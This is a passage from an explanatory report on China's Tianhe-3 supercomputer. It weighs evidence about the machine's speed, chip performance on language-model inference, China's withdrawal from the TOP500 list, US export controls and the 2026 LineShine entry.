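Han and colleagues simulated how steel in the pressure vessel of a nuclear reactor becomes brittle over decades. Their program divides the steel into small cubes and uses a neural network to choose which atom moves next. In the Tianhe-3 simulation, each cube represented 844 billion atoms. They tested the program's *strong scaling*, which is how much faster it runs a problem of fixed size as nodes are added. With 409,600 cubes, it ran 29.4 times as fast on 8,192 nodes as on 256. Perfect scaling would have made it 32 times as fast on 32 times as many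 nodes, so the strong-scaling efficiency was 29.4 / 32 = 92%.

This percentage has little bearing on LINPACK efficiency. Strong-scaling efficiency compares a program's speed with its own speed on fewer nodes, not with the machine's peak, so a program can run at 5% of peak and still scale perfectly. The simulation was easy to scale because each cube evolves without exchanging data with the others, and a node that finishes one cube takes the next from a queue. LINPACK requires nodes to communicate constantly. The simulation also used 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic for the neural network, so it did not test FP64 speed.

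The small share of nodes used is not evidence that the rest are missing. The same team used only 16,384 of OceanLight's 107,520 nodes, about 15%, but other researchers have used 98,304 of them, or 91%. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (Guo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes that larger run, which simulated burning methane and liquid oxygen, as in a rocket engine.

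Guo and colleagues report that their program sustained 439 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, or 32.3% of peak. The nodes they used must therefore have had a combined peak of about 1.36 exaflops. At the same peak per node, all 107,520 nodes would reach 1.49 exaflops, in line with the published 1.5. The simulation ran at 1.18 exaflops when it used 16-bit numbers for part of the work. OceanLight has no official LINPACK result either, but estimates of its size no longer depend on leaks. A comparable run on Tianhe-3 would need about 100,000 nodes.

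In November 2021 The Next Platform wrote that the teams behind both exascale machines, Tianhe-3 and Sunway OceanLight, had confirmed their existence through submissions for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific work on supercomputers. It then referred to "the Sunway system in particular", and the only submission it discussed was a quantum simulation on OceanLight. The claim is well founded for OceanLight but unsupported for Tianhe-3.

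Entries in other rankings do not show whether the full machine reached exascale. Graph500 ranks computers by speed, and Green Graph500 ranks them by energy efficiency on the same task. One Graph500 list has a "Tianhe Exa-node Prototype" in 27th place, just below an IBM system with 1,960 nodes, but judging by its name, this is a test system. NUDT's *Tianhe supercomputer tops GreenGraph 500 Big Data and Small Data ranking* (2024) reports first places for Tianhe systems in Tianjin and Changsha, but a machine does not have to be large to rank first in energy efficiency.

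### Why FP64 speed does not measure AI capability

Even a confirmed LINPACK result would be a poor guide to how well Tianhe-3 runs AI models, which mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Many AI chips have special circuits that make them far faster on such short numbers, by an amount that varies from chip to chip. According to TOP500, the Chinese machine LineShine leads the June 2026 TOP500 list but ranked fourth on HPL-MxP, a related test that allows shorter numbers.

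The MT-3000 gains relatively little speed from using shorter numbers. Its FP16 peak is 32.4 teraflops, so 110,000 chips would have a peak of about 3.6 exaflops. Han and colleagues also used the Chinese machine Tecorigin, which has 4,096 AI accelerators in 512 nodes and an FP16 peak of 1.31 exaflops. That is more than a third of Tianhe-3's calculated FP16 peak, from less than half a percent as many nodes.

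Memory speed is a more serious limit. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), a language model must read all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes in FP16. At 120 gigabytes a second, an MT-3000 can read the whole model about nine times a second, compared with about 138 times for the Nvidia A800, a graphics processor made for the Chinese market. Serving many requests together helps, because each reading of the parameters then produces a token for every request.

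Lu and colleagues wrote software to reduce this handicap. It combines several steps of the calculation so that intermediate results stay in on-chip memory, and it uses separate groups of chips to read prompts and to generate answers. They tested it on Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts of 512 or 1,024 tokens and answers of 128. They also ran the same models on Nvidia chips with DeepSpeed, a widely used software library. To match the two sides by peak FP16 speed, they compared eight MT-3000 chips with two of Nvidia's older V100S processors, and ten with one A800.

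| Model size (parameters) | 2 V100S, 512-token prompts | 8 MT-3000, 512-token prompts | 2 V100S, 1,024-token prompts | 8 MT-3000, 1,024-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 481 | 781 | 263 | 456 |
| 13 billion | 273 | 241 | 145 | 169 |
| 30 billion | 7.7 | 81 | 4.1 | 46 |
| 70 billion | out of memory | 64 | out of memory | 41 |

For the smallest model, the Chinese chips processed 62% to 73% more tokens per second than the V100S pair and 67% to 84% more than the A800. The much larger lead at 30 billion parameters comes mostly from memory size. In FP16, a model of that size takes up 60 of the 64 gigabytes on two V100S cards, which leaves almost no memory for the rest of the computation, while eight MT-3000 nodes have 1,024 gigabytes in total.

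The order is reversed when single chips are compared. On the 7-billion-parameter model with short prompts, one V100S produced about 240 tokens a second and one MT-3000 about 98. An A800 matched the throughput of five or six MT-3000s. Faster software might widen that gap, since Lu and colleagues say that vLLM, which they did not test, raises throughput two to four times.

If all 110,000 nodes served copies of the small model at this rate, they would match between 18,000 and 20,000 A800s running DeepSpeed. Their combined peak FP16 speed equals that of about 11,400 A800s, and their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 6,800. None of these estimates applies to training a large model, which requires the chips to exchange data continually. Lu and colleagues tested only how the chips run finished models.

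## What China's absence from the TOP500 list does and does not show

Tianhe-3 has never appeared on the TOP500 list. The list's organisers rank results that operators send them and do not test computers themselves, so a missing machine may be slow or unfinished, or it may be fast but not submitted by its owner.

### How a machine gets on the list

To enter the TOP500, an operator runs LINPACK and submits the result with the machine's manufacturer, location, year of installation, processors and memory. The list accepts new entries until early June and late October. Its rules require a standard elimination method in full FP64 arithmetic. Operators may not use faster matrix multiplication algorithms, or calculate at lower precision and correct the answer afterwards. The organisers check a random sample of entries with the sites and can exclude a machine built only to score well.

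The LINPACK test takes hours. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends running the largest problem that fits in memory, using about 80% of it. According to Dongarra, the Shenzhen machine LineShine solved a system of 37.6 million equations, which took about four and a half hours at its LINPACK speed of 2.198 exaflops. Tianhe-3, running at one exaflops, would take about ten hours to solve a problem that filled 80% of the memory of 110,000 MT-3000 nodes.

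Operators often run LINPACK to check a new machine without publishing the result. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* gives China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois as examples of sites that stay off the list. Most big cloud companies do not seek a place either, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). Reuters also cites a study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues that found xAI's Colossus was probably already more powerful than El Capitan, then first on the list.

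Tianhe-3 is fast enough to make the list. At 75% efficiency, the 8,192 nodes that Han and colleagues used would score about 70 petaflops on LINPACK. A machine needed 2.66 petaflops to enter the list in June 2026 and 21.85 to reach the top 100, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Even this small part of Tianhe-3 would have ranked well within the top 100, so Tianhe-3's absence almost certainly reflects a decision not to submit it.

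### When China stopped submitting

Sources disagree about when China withdrew, partly because they mix two groups of machines: the few flagships that compete for the top places, and the ordinary systems, many of them in commercial data centres, that make up most of any country's entries.

| List | Chinese systems | US systems |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 160 | 169 |
| November 2017 | 202 | 143 |
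| November 2020 | 212 | not given |
| June 2021 | 186 | 123 |
| November 2021 | 173 | 150 |
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 175 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

The 2017 figures come from Feldman's *China Pulls Ahead of U.S. in Latest TOP500 List* (2017). insideHPC's *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List* (2021) reports the fall from 212 to 186, for which the organisers had no definitive explanation. TOP500 gives the next drop, to 173. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) has the latest count.

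China seems to have stopped submitting its flagship systems in about 2021, the date given in Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. That date fits the leaks about OceanLight and Tianhe-3. If both ran LINPACK in March 2021, the June list was the first that either could have joined. A year later, China's highest-ranked entries were still Sunway TaihuLight, which first led the list in 2016, and Tianhe-2A, according to the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500*.

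Reuters says that China stopped submitting systems in 2023 and had traded first place with the United States and Japan until then. But no Chinese machine had led since 2017, so 2023 makes more sense as the date when submissions of ordinary systems ended. An unnamed Chinese scientist gave an earlier date, saying in mid-2022 that supercomputing research institutions had "halted indefinitely" their reports to the TOP500, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

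Other accounts attribute the decline to American export restrictions in 2019. The counts do not show a break that year, since China had more systems on the list in November 2020 than in November 2017.

The number of entries also takes time to fall after submissions stop, because an old machine stays on the list until enough faster ones push it off. The system in last place on the June 2026 list had ranked 475th six months earlier. The number of Chinese systems could therefore have fallen from 173 to 18 without anyone withdrawing a machine, as long as few new ones were added.

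### The American measures

US export controls are the usual explanation for the withdrawal. The main one is the Entity List, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security added NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Tianjin, Guangzhou and Changsha to its Entity List on 18 February 2015. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the official notice, says that NUDT had used American processors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that the US government believed the two machines served "nuclear explosive activities". The bureau was to consider licence applications case by case.

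In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security added Sugon, three chip companies linked to it and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology to its Entity List. The bureau would presume that licence applications for them should be denied, and it extended this presumption to NUDT, which was already on the list. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) names Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the three leaders of China's exascale programme. It also says that NUDT had been buying goods under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, at four addresses missing from its original entry.

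The third round took effect on 8 April 2021. It covered Phytium, two organisations that design Sunway chips, and the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), all seven had acquired American goods for activities that supported China's military, military modernisation or weapons of mass destruction programmes.

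Within a week, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured Phytium's chips, stopped taking new orders from it, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. Phytium had to supply its server customers from stock. TelecomLive's *After US restricts trade with Beijing, Taiwan's TSMC suspends orders* reports that, according to the newspaper's source, TSMC would still complete earlier orders. The consequences for Tianhe-3 are less clear. A machine built from MT-3000 chips does not need Phytium processors, and NUDT had already been under licensing restrictions for six years.

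The first round of Entity List additions did not make China leave the TOP500. Sunway TaihuLight took first place the following year, and NUDT's Tianhe-2A, upgraded after that round, was also ranked. The timing fits the third round better, since the number of Chinese systems on the TOP500 fell by 26 two months later. But most operators of ordinary systems were not on the Entity List, so the additions alone cannot explain that drop.

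### The competing explanations

Jack Dongarra, the TOP500 co-founder, is the main named source for the claim that the Chinese authorities forbade submissions. Chinese colleagues told him they "were not permitted" to submit information about their machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*, which summarises his 2024 interview with the Wall Street Journal. His account is second-hand, but he knows the Chinese teams and would have received their results. It indicates a prohibition but does not establish who ordered it or why.

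Dongarra attributes the silence to fear of American restrictions. He speculated that having the world's fastest computer might provoke the United States into cutting off more technology, according to Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* (2023). The unnamed Chinese scientist blamed "trade frictions". Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, wrote in 2022 that companies that did well on the TOP500 risked being blacklisted, and repeated its accusation against Washington in *Supercomputing becoming a 'covert war?'* (2024). The newspaper has an obvious interest in blaming the United States, but its account agrees with Dongarra's.

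This explanation is weaker because NUDT and the Tianjin centre were already on the Entity List. They could still have wanted to protect suppliers that were not listed, and Phytium's loss of TSMC showed how quickly a listing could cut off chip production. A TOP500 entry normally names the processor, which would give American officials a starting point for identifying those suppliers.

Dongarra's statements are much weaker evidence about speed. In 2022 he said that the performance of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 "remains a mystery" because he had received no benchmark runs. In 2023 he told Ling, "They have not run the benchmarks", which contradicts the leaks about LINPACK runs in 2021. By 2024 he was saying that China had faster machines than the United States. According to Tom's Hardware, he based this on scientific papers and conversations with colleagues. He did not report a LINPACK result for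 Tianhe-3 on any of these occasions.

A second explanation is military secrecy. NUDT is a military university, and Cho's *First Enforcement of US Supercomputer Sanctions... TSMC Halts Supply to Phytium* cites a Washington Post report that Chinese military researchers had used Phytium-based supercomputers to develop hypersonic missiles. China's own 2024 ranking also described some of the leading systems without naming them, and it included no exascale machine, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. The 100 systems totalled 1.406 exaflops, too little to include both OceanLight and Tianhe-3 at their rumoured speeds.

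Secrecy is a poor explanation for withholding Tianhe-3's LINPACK score, because a score reveals very little about what a computer is used for. The United States submits a score for El Capitan, which it uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. NUDT has published the MT-3000's design, and outside researchers have published Tianhe-3's approximate number of nodes. This information is more useful to a foreign analyst than the machine's TOP500 rank would be. Secrecy may still explain why nobody describes Tianhe-3's military work.

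Tianhe-3 may also have been slower, later or less reliable than the leaks suggested. Lower speed alone would not explain its absence in 2021. Fugaku led both lists that year with 442 petaflops, so a Chinese machine could have taken first place with about a third of the 1.3 exaflops that Kahaner reported. A delay would better explain the absence, since the centre missed its 2020 target and the American machine Frontier had passed one exaflops by the time the June 2022 list came out.

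Reliability is harder to judge. The standard LINPACK program cannot continue after losing a node, and a ten-hour run on 110,000 nodes takes 1.1 million node-hours. To expect no more than one failure in that time, nodes would have to average about 125 years between failures. The operator could shorten the run by solving a smaller problem, though this usually lowers the measured speed. Fugaku completed its test with 158,976 nodes, so Tianhe-3's size alone does not rule out a successful run.

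A general policy of keeping Chinese systems off the list explains why Tianhe-3 and OceanLight are missing and why so many ordinary Chinese systems disappeared. A technical failure in Tianjin would explain only Tianhe-3's absence. Fear of sanctions is the best-supported reason for such a policy. The policy would keep Tianhe-3 off the list whether it was fast or disappointing, so its absence is hardly evidence either way about its speed.

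Several observations could help to separate the explanations:

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| NUDT submits a new machine after moving all chip production to China | It had been protecting foreign suppliers |
| Civilian centres keep submitting flagships while NUDT submits none | Military secrecy |
| Users publish an FP64 run on about 100,000 Tianhe-3 nodes | The machine is large and works, so the reason lies elsewhere |
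| Users report frequent node failures, or never get beyond a small part of the machine | It is unreliable or smaller than described |
| A late TOP500 entry gives the year of installation | Whether the machine existed in 2021 |

### LineShine and the 2026 lists

China returned to the top of the list in June 2026 with LineShine, a previously unlisted machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. It reached 2.198 exaflops on LINPACK, about 80% of its peak of 2.736, and drew 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). El Capitan came second with 1.809 exaflops.

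LineShine's submission surprised observers more than its speed did. Addison Snell, head of the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he had not expected China to seek recognition for the machine. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California saw the submission as an attempt to persuade the world that export controls are useless. Tom's Hardware gives more practical reasons for it. LineShine reportedly received no public funding, which would make disclosure less politically sensitive, and its parts are all Chinese, so the United States has less to cut off.

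The point about Chinese parts fits the sanctions explanation well, although nobody has publicly confirmed who makes the processor. Dongarra's report on LineShine omits the manufacturer and the production process. A centre can evidently enter the TOP500 without revealing where its chips are made, so protecting suppliers is a weaker reason for keeping Tianhe-3 off the list.

LineShine's owners were already on the Entity List. The 2021 notice lists the Shenzhen centre and gives "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center", the name of LineShine's builder, as one of its aliases. An organisation on the list can therefore submit a record-breaking machine if the Chinese authorities allow it. Either the authorities had relaxed their policy by 2026 or they made an exception.

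LineShine proves that China can build an exascale machine and is sometimes willing to disclose one. It is much weaker evidence about Tianhe-3, because the two machines share little hardware. LineShine's LX2 processor has a peak of 60.3 teraflops, about five times that of the MT-3000, and its fastest memory delivers about 4 terabytes a second, compared with 120 gigabytes for the MT-3000. LineShine has 22,680 nodes, about a fifth of the number reported for Tianhe-3, so a LINPACK run involves coordinating far fewer computers. Work on LineShine's hardware began only in 2023, two years after the first leaks about Tianhe-3.

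LineShine is connected to the Tianhe machines through people and software. According to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026), LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs the supercomputing centres in Shenzhen and in Guangzhou, the home of Tianhe-2 and Tianhe Xingyi. LineShine also runs Kylin, the operating system family used on Tianhe-1A. This shared expertise makes it more plausible that Chinese engineers could get a large Tianhe machine to work, but it does not show how fast the one in Tianjin is.

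Submitting Tianhe-3 now would bring its owners much less prestige than it would have in 2021. The calculations based on Han and colleagues' figures put its LINPACK speed between 0.95 and 1.31 exaflops, which would rank it between fourth and sixth on the latest list.

That list, published on 16 November 2026, again has LineShine in first place and includes no exascale Tianhe. According to TOP500 (2026), the top ten had not changed since June and China had entered "no other big system". The Swiss machine Alps is tenth, with 434.9 petaflops, so nobody has submitted a result for Tianhe-3 above that speed.
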